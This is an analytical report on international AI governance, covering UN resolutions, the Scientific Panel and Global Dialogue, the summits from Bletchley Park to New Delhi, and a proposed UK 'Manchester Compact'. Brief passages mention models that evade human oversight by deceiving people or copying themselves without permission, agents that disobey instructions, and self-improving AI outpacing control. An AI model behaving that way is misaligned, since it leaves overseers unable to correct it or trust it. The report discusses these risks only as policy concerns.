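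Giving countries access to an AI model in exchange for safety commitments does not work if anyone can download the model. The supplier canntake it back from a country that breaks its commitments, and a country that made none can download the same file. Inspections modelled on those for nuclear material fail too, because nobody can count the copies.

Differentiated responsibilities work better because they place the duty on the developer before release, when it can still make a difference. Sharing money is also still possible, although a company that gives its model away may have less profit to share.

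Release is therefore the decision that matters. In the worked example, a developer could still release the model after waiting six months, but could not undo publishing the weights too early. Being unable to reverse a release hardly matters for a modest model that gives farm advice. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the developer should withhold the weights until outside testers have checked for that ability, and perhaps for longer if they find it.

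*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests spreading the benefits in the meantime by letting people use the model on the developer's computers, with light monitoring for misuse. It also mentions models that nobody can retrain or trick into dangerous tasks. If developers could build those reliably, much of the conflict over open weights would disappear.

Hosted access brings back the dependence that the South Centre wants to avoid, because the company can switch it off. Governments could reduce this dependence by running the model in a jointly controlled regional data centre, or by signing a contract that lets the supplier cut off service only for safety reasons confirmed by an outside body. Developing countries would need a say in choosing that body and in setting the threshold above which developers keep their weights private. A threshold set too low would keep useful models from clinics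 without making anyone much safer.

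## Negotiations in the UN General Assembly and the Global Dialogue

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries that want a say over frontier models have good reason to ask for it there. Since 2024 the members have adopted a digital compact and two resolutions on AI, and have set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They agreed fairly easily that AI should serve development and be safe, but have had more trouble agreeing on what the UN may do about either.

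### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

American diplomats negotiated resolution 78/265 for about three months, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. More than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored China's resolution 78/311, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote, on 1 July.

China and the United States each had reasons to back the other's resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two complementary, since the American one was general and China's dealt with capacity-building. The American mission said it had worked to get the language on trustworthy AI and human rights from its March resolution into the Chinese text. Both governments also want developing countries' votes on other matters, and opposing a resolution about training and computing power for those countries would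 not have helped win them.

Neither text committed its supporters to much. Resolution 78/311 calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, and China probably had American export controls in mind. But the resolution is only a recommendation, so the United States could co-sponsor it and keep its controls. The exchange of support is therefore weak evidence that the two powers agreed about AI, though it suggests that in 2024 both thought the General Assembly was worth some effort.

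### From the advisory body's proposals to resolution 79/325

Guterres's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them, while most belonged to none. It did not recommend creating an international AI agency yet, but said one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund.

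Later that month the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to add an amendment about keeping the UN out of states' domestic affairs, but members voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. In the Compact, members promised to create the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on those details, and members adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

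The table shows how some of the experts' proposals changed on the way.

| Subject | Advisory body's proposal, 2024 | What UN members had agreed by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports when new risks emerge | One yearly summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, in 2026 and 2027 |
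| Serious AI incidents | Governments would share them voluntarily at the dialogue | Not among the Dialogue's seven themes |
| Money | A global fund | A report on voluntary ways to finance capacity-building |

For anyone concerned about frontier AI, the most serious omission is probably the item on incidents. The advisory body had in mind incidents that overwhelm a government's own agencies, and an AI agent's attack on a small state's banks would fit that description well. The state can still raise such an attack under another theme, such as safety, but resolution 79/325 does not ask anyone to tell other governments about it.

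The Panel reports yearly on a technology that changes every few months, so its reports will often describe models that companies have already replaced. It has partly made up for this by publishing thematic briefs between reports.

Member states also limited both bodies to non-military AI. Governments already discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and any one state can block a decision in those talks. States with advanced armed forces were unlikely to let independent scientists examine their programmes, so leaving out military uses probably made consensus on the rest possible.

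The division between civilian and military AI is hard to maintain in practice. In his opening speech to the Dialogue, which appears in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres said that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but that "AI does not respect that line". The Panel may study whether criminals could use a frontier model against a power grid, but its remit excludes a government's own plan to do so. It also excludes the possibility that commanders lose control of a military system, even though people at war have a strong reason to hand decisions over to AI quickly.

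### The American objection and the vote on the Panel

In September 2025, less than a month after the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, the United States rejected the idea behind it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a Security Council debate that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Guterres launched the Dialogue the day after the debate.

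*UN AI Governance*, an explainer from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, presents the Dialogue as a place for discussion that produces nothing binding, so "centralized control" does not describe it well. Kratsios's concern makes more sense as a prediction, because voluntary standards can become obligations when governments copy them into law or buyers insist on them. A country with most of the leading developers would have the most to lose from standards it disliked. His government did not oppose every international project involving AI. That same week, President Trump told the Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons and hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

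The disagreement came to a vote in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and America's European allies all in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and Ukraine had complained about a candidate whom Russia had nominated, but the vote was not about whether advanced AI is dangerous. It left the Panel with broad support everywhere except in the United States, where it most needs cooperation. Nobody outside the leading American companies can see most of the evidence about their newest models, and the Panel has no power to demand it.

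### What the consultation measured

In the written consultation before the Geneva session, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The form had no question on whether development or safety matters more, so the rankings should not be read as a poll on that issue.

OECD (2026) reproduces the question in its own submission. Respondents could select up to four of the seven themes of resolution 79/325 that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Because they were choosing priorities for their own entity, a ministry in a country without frontier developers might consider loss of control the greater danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can act on that.

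The form also let respondents choose both capacity-building and safety, as the technology companies' trade association CCIA did in its submission (CCIA, 2026). If the ranking counts how many respondents in each group chose a theme, it can make small differences look large. Suppose nine of ten governments and nine of ten charities choose both themes, the tenth government chooses only capacity-building, and the tenth charity chooses only safety. Capacity-building then ranks first among governments and safety first among charities, even though 18 of the 20 respondents chose both. The press release that announced the rankings gives their order but not the margins.

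The 1,500 submissions do not represent the world's population or its governments. If all 193 member states had written once, they would account for about 13% of the total. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society was the largest group. This is evidence against the idea that safety did well outside government only because Western organisations wrote most of the replies. But civil society groups, such as the Global South Alliance, often use "safe" to mean something much broader than control of frontier models.

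The rankings are reasonable evidence that governments want to work on capacity-building, but they do little to show that governments would accept more risk to get it, because nobody asked them to give anything up.

### The statements in Geneva

Sources disagree about attendance at the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, gives the same number of countries and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EEAS reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Guterres told the audience that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but the UN count implies that about 30 of them were absent.

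In the discussion on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with capacity-building as its focus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He described digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being "coerced into taking sides". This definition would appeal to a government that buys from both American and Chinese companies. It gives little guidance on what the government should do if the product it chooses turns out to be dangerous, though Jia also called for a "secure" and "reliable" digital future.

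The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola of the European Commission, talked more about risk. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he noted that frontier AI was quickly gaining new abilities and warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue advances "at any cost". His examples of harm were the manipulation and exploitation of children, attacks on power grids, the use of energy and water, financial instability, and lost income for artists and journalists. He did not mention loss of control, and he discussed biotechnology only as an opportunity, in the design of proteins and drugs.

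Much of Viola's speech was about growth. He promised an "AI-first approach" and more computing power for Europe, and argued that there would be "no adoption without trust". On this argument, safety is useful partly because it makes people willing to buy AI. The General Assembly reasoned similarly in resolution 78/265, which treated harm as an obstacle to development. The EU and the developing countries therefore have more in common than a split between safety and development suggests. However, an argument based on customers' trust offers little protection against dangers that customers do not notice.

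The United States sent working-level officials. Tanner and colleagues report that its speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption and growth. At home, however, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models a month earlier. According to Tanner and colleagues, it lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and rules out any licence requirement. The American objection in Geneva was thus mainly to a UN role and to compulsory rules.

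The joint statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for an approach to AI grounded in international human rights law.

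The scholars conclude that governments disagree about the need for such an approach. That may be true, but the omissions are only modest evidence for it. Japan signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in 2025, so an omission from a short speech hardly shows that it is opposed. Uruguay, a G77 member, included in its own statement what the bloc's compromise text left out.

The scholars think universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. They found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

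### The session on safety

The organisers grouped the seven themes into four clusters. United Nations web pages show safety in the same cluster as interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. This grouping shaped the discussion on the second morning. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, the opening speakers spent much of their time on how rules differ.

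A United Arab Emirates adviser said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI", and that when a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn of it. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said his company had tried to use AI to match requirements in different rulebooks. It found that in an international standard "transparency" meant explaining a model, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other.

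Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session, proposed a limited start before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. These measures would help both the development and safety sides of the dispute. A Kenyan regulator could reuse a test from Brazil instead of paying for a new one, and could learn sooner about a dangerous fault. The measures would also restore some of the incident-sharing that was in the advisory body's report but not in resolution 79/325. However, making countries' rules compatible would not ensure that the rules were strong enough.

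Speakers did raise the question of control. The clearest example in the session's early speeches came from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Its representative repeated the Panel's warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and applied it to the post. If one organisation's agent wrongly holds a parcel at customs, he said, every other organisation along the route is affected. He asked that a person remain accountable for such decisions and that people be able to trace and contest them.

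Those measures, like the review of a wrongly stopped pension, would do little against an agent that resisted correction. Bogantes Zamora came closer to that problem when she listed "effective revocation", the ability to withdraw an agent's authority to act, among the things rules for agents should include. A government could write this into a contract now, but it works only if the agent loses its access when someone revokes it, which an engineer would have to test.

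Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, was the other co-chair. She called for precautionary action on "the most severe risks", guided by independent experts, and on the risks to vulnerable groups such as children. She also wanted independent bodies to verify what companies disclose, because governments cannot determine from disclosure alone whether a system is safe.

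### What the Co-Chairs agreed to report

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UNIN published an abstract with the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
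- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of the four points on which the Co-Chairs saw convergence is about catastrophic risk or loss of control, but speakers did raise these dangers. Kawamori introduced the meeting by asking whether AI could benefit humanity without "catastrophic harm". Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks, and the postal union's representative spoke about agents that disobey. The four points do not cover everything in the 18-page summary.

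López and Tammsaar acknowledged some of the disagreement, saying that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). These differences cover most of what a government would need to settle before agreeing to limits on frontier models.

Civil society groups had wanted a much firmer summary. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum, asked governments to treat AI as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one" and to make precaution the starting point for developing and using AI. They also wanted the summary to name systems that governments should ban or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance,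 social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Human rights advocates and people worried about catastrophe could therefore support some of the same bans. Neither bans nor precaution appears among the four areas of agreement.

Child protection advanced further than any other safety question. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the summary's recurring themes, and Viola had listed it first among his examples of harm. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not deploy systems that children can access unless those systems undergo child-specific tests and independent oversight. They should prevent their systems from producing sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. Their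 systems should also connect children in distress with people who can help.

Taken literally, the pledge on testing would require companies to prove many frontier models safe for children before release, under outside observation, because children can reach most popular chatbots. The tests would cover sexual content and encouragement of self-harm but would not detect an ability to design a pathogen. Still, a government that accepts the principle for children has accepted that a company's own assurance is not enough, so it would need a different reason to reject independent tests for catastrophic risks.

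### The second Dialogue

The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their predecessors had to report what people said, but the new co-chairs have the harder job of holding talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly has so far authorised no session after New York, according to Tanner and colleagues, whereas the Panel has a three-year mandate. The UN could therefore have scientists reporting on dangers but no regular meeting where governments discuss them.

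*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, January 2026) proposed that governments develop a framework for evaluating frontier AI alongside one for capacity. Having both frameworks would let a developing country support tests of the most advanced models without giving up its main request. It would also keep governments from counting new training courses as progress on both evaluation and capacity.

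Speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 suggest that some governments are ready to discuss limits on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the technology's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

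Erdoğan's convention could bind the states that ratified it, but it would take years to negotiate and the United States would probably stay out. The co-chairs could use Pakistan's position sooner. Pakistan accepts that frontier developers may have to slow down, and asks that countries waiting for the technology not lose access to it as a result. To turn that position into a common understanding, governments would have to specify which models the slower pace applies to, who decides when it ends, and what poorer countries can use in the meantime.

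## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Alongside the UN talks, governments have met at a series of summits where the host chooses the theme and invites the guests. The United Kingdom called the first, in November 2023, an AI Safety Summit. Later hosts dropped "safety" from the name, and the word does not appear in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

| Summit | Host's stated purpose | Who signed | Treatment of frontier risks |
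|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Joint research, and national policies based on risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI in the public interest | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A reference to earlier voluntary commitments |
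| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI for people, planet and progress | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | A voluntary library of tools for trustworthy AI |

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Development was on the agenda from the start. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies" to help developing countries build AI capacity. But they planned work only on frontier risk. They would build a shared scientific understanding of it, and each country would write policies to deal with it. The scientific work has lasted better, mainly through the International AI Safety Report.

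Six months later in Seoul, South Korea and the United Kingdom gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. Leaders of only ten countries and the EU endorsed the main political text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), while ministers from a larger group agreed on a longer one.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was nonetheless more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration had been. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless the developer adds safeguards, and hoped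 to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, sixteen companies also agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but China is not listed as a signatory of the ministers' statement.

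The Paris statement contains no thresholds and sets no new date for them. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend the two earlier summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging the commitments without endorsing them. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

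Several companies published frameworks, so the companies kept their promise better than the governments kept theirs, but there was no shared government standard to compare those frameworks with.

### Two refusals in Paris

France presented the Paris meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, as a summit about action. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) stressed "unprecedented opportunities" in areas such as health, education and work. The signatories promised to narrow inequalities between countries and help developing ones build AI capacity. Several of them launched a platform to support public-interest projects with data, computing power, training and finance. Participants also discussed how much energy AI uses, for the first time at these summits.

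The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice-President J.D. Vance used his speech to promote growth. DW reported that he also warned against cheap technology that could chain a country to "an authoritarian master". A year later, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described Vance's aim as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

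The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. The two governments therefore seem to have wanted opposite changes, since American officials objected to too much international governance while British officials wanted more detail about how it would work.

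The United Kingdom's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration weakens its explanation for refusing to sign the Paris one, because the New Delhi text contains even less on global governance and nothing on national security. After the Paris refusal, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Perhaps British ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington, since the two governments made the same choice both times. But two cases don't prove much, and the British concern about security was probably at least partly sincere, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit.

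### India's people, planet and progress

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and was the first country in the Global South to host one of the AI summits. It organised its agenda around three "sutras", or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Under these, seven working groups, called "chakras", covered skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

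Each subject in the resulting declaration has at least one voluntary initiative attached to it. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes these:

- A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation.
- A Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find successful uses of AI and copy them.
- A Trusted AI Commons, which collects technical tools, benchmarks and advice that anyone can adapt.
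- An International Network of AI for Science Institutions, to share research capacity.

The other initiatives are a platform for exchanging lessons on social empowerment, and principles and handbooks on retraining workers and building efficient AI systems. The signatories only "take note" of most of the initiatives, so a country could endorse the declaration without joining any of them.

The two commons could still be useful. A health ministry might use the Impact Commons to learn how India runs its AI eye screening, and a Kenyan hospital could share its Kiswahili test questions through the Trusted AI Commons. But the declaration provides no money for running a screening programme like India's.

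The Trusted AI Commons is also the part of the declaration closest to the Seoul plan on thresholds. It can give a regulator a test for a chatbot, but it does not commit any government to decide which results would be unacceptable. Companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul they pledged to publish safety frameworks, whereas frontier companies' voluntary commitments in New Delhi included sharing evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

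### How many countries signed in New Delhi

Early reports gave a lower total because countries kept joining after the summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 24 February, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined. An earlier list of 89 names on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026) includes Bangladesh but not the other two.

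The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, which brings the total to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas). This is the most complete official list, so the correct count is 92 countries and organisations, not 92 countries.

### Why Washington and Beijing both endorsed it

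*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which is not binding. Neither country had to change its policy to endorse it, and each could find parts of it to like.

American officials probably liked the declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. It also leaves out most of what they had reportedly disliked in Paris. The Paris signatories referred to gender equality, human rights, the UN's scientific panel and help for developing countries, none of which appears in the New Delhi text. Two of India's working groups were called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the declaration changed these headings to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

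Chinese officials could point to the passages on open-source applications, national sovereignty and access to AI for all countries, which resemble what China has asked for since 2023. The word "access" suits both the United States and China especially well, because an American exporter and a Chinese trainer can both claim to provide it.

Neither government has explained its decision in these terms, so this is an inference from the text and their earlier positions. It would be a mistake to attribute every omission to the United States, because Russia, Iran and Myanmar also endorsed the New Delhi declaration and may have preferred a text that did not mention human rights.

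### Two explanations for the shift

The summits' agenda may have changed because hosts and participants became more varied, so the summits took up what more countries wanted. It may also have changed because the United States put growth first after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The timing suggests that the hosts mattered most at the beginning and that American policy played a larger role at the end.

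In May 2024, almost six months before Trump won the election, the Seoul ministers were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and had put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The Biden administration signed their statement.

According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), EU delegations had approved the Paris text by the evening of 6 February, 17 days after Trump's inauguration and five days before Vance spoke. The only change noted in the copy circulated on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is "a minor update in the title". The French may have softened some wording in the hope of an American signature, but they can hardly have chosen the theme for that reason, and the United States did not sign.

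American diplomats had a year to influence the text before the New Delhi summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, so Kratsios's speech at the summit came too late to affect it. American officials could have asked for changes to earlier drafts, however. The omissions and the new headings are consistent with such requests but don't prove that any were made.

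The growing number of signatories explains less of the summits' change in emphasis than it seems to. Of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 25 had been at Bletchley Park, so new membership cannot account for the change in emphasis there. The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley Park to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, but their share of all signatory countries rose only from about 11% to 13%. More than half the countries that signed in Paris were European.

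Not every developing country followed the summits' shift towards development. Nigeria signed at the first three summits but is not on the New Delhi list of signatories. South Africa, which signed in Paris, is also missing from that list. The lists do not give reasons for these absences.

The choice of host therefore seems to matter more than the number of attendees. But hosts also want investment. CSIS reports that France secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion at its summit, and Nolan describes a $200 billion boost for India. A government that hopes to attract investors has a reason to talk about opportunity, whether or not it is thinking about poor countries.

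### Growth without a development aim

The American position can sound like the development-centred one. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that developing countries were falling behind in AI adoption and named shortages of finance and technical skill as obstacles. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries. Badly designed rules can have these effects, but he gave no example.

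His remedy was to help countries buy American technology. He announced new AI programmes at several US finance agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send volunteers to help countries use imported AI in public services. He also promised to include companies from partner countries and avoid tying customers to one supplier. These offers could be very useful to a health ministry with no engineers. But Kratsios also said that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", so a customer that wanted a say over the next model would have to negotiate with the seller.

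India accepted part of this approach during its own summit. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, and signed a bilateral statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026).

In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a broader statement in Washington. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the full text in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories want "pro-growth" regulation, secure supplies of energy, minerals and chips, and more private investment in data centres and models. They would also explore jointly exporting their AI stack to "partner countries".

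The statement does not mention developing countries, the AI divide or capacity-building. Its signatories want to expand access to computing power, which might benefit poor countries, but the statement does not make that benefit a test of success. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) notes that the statement is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration, which had only 25 signatories by August.

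Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Kenya with a US government loan. Someone who puts growth first could count the investment, the chip sales and the rise in AI use as success. Someone who puts development first would also ask whether rural clinics can afford the service, whether Kenyan engineers learn to run it, and what happens if the company leaves. Both might support the project, but they would disagree about renewing the loan if, after ten years, foreign staff still ran everything and only banks in Nairobi used it.

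The same growth-first approach shaped the American presidency of the G20 in 2026. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September, presents AI as a source of productivity and industrial growth. Companies, research institutions and others can use the compact to support voluntary objectives, including sharing advice on adopting AI and preparing workers for it (G20, 2026).

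### The Manchester Compact

The next country to lead the G20 wants to use it for safety. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was already presenting his country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the British presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

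- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham worried most that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted him as saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". He also pointed to a recent attack on the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished.

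The first guardrail deals with loss of control more directly than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. So far it is a goal, and the UN's scientists have found no reliable way to achieve it for highly autonomous systems. The Seoul ministers at least planned to define the point at which a model became too dangerous without safeguards. The British AI Security Institute has promised details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards could revive the Seoul plan if they include thresholds and specify what a developer must do after crossing one.

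The G20 works by consensus, so it needs American agreement, which will be difficult to get because the United States rejects global governance of AI. A voluntary arrangement might be more acceptable, since Trump's order on frontier models already lets developers give his government early access to them. Independent checks would be harder to accept, because they could reveal commercial secrets and let foreigners judge American companies.

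For developing countries, the most useful part of the announcement may be Burnham's offer to open the institute's expertise to other governments. A country without its own testing team could ask the British institute whether a model's safeguards work in that country's main language. But the announcement includes no funding for computing power or skills, so it offers little to a government that puts capacity-building first.

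Some developing countries had asked for similar safeguards before Burnham did. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reports that he wanted effective human oversight, safety built in at the design stage, and strict limits on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Three months later, the New Delhi declaration did not mention human oversight. The omission is therefore poor evidence of his government's views on control, and may show more about what 90 countries could accept.

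Pakistan's warning in September that slowing frontier development must not become "gatekeeping" is a likely objection to the Manchester Compact too. Most developing countries are not in the G20. South Africa is its only African member state, though the African Union also has a seat. Barbados, whose prime minister called for a "kill switch" a week before Burnham's statement, has no seat of its own. British officials could answer part of the objection by consulting developing countries outside the G20 before settling the text.

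### Geneva in 2027

The next summit in the series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026), the organisers have two priorities, which they call complementary: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. They have deliberately left room in the agenda for new developments.

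Switzerland has put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the 2027 Geneva AI summit. She used to head CERN, a large European laboratory that many countries fund and share, so she has experience with the kind of institution that some people want for AI. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence its agenda or results.

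The organisers of the Geneva summit are holding consultations beforehand with governments, researchers, companies and civil society. A developing country could use these to ask for a joint testing centre, while a government worried about loss of control could ask for the thresholds ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo, so any work left unfinished in Geneva will again depend on what the next host wants.
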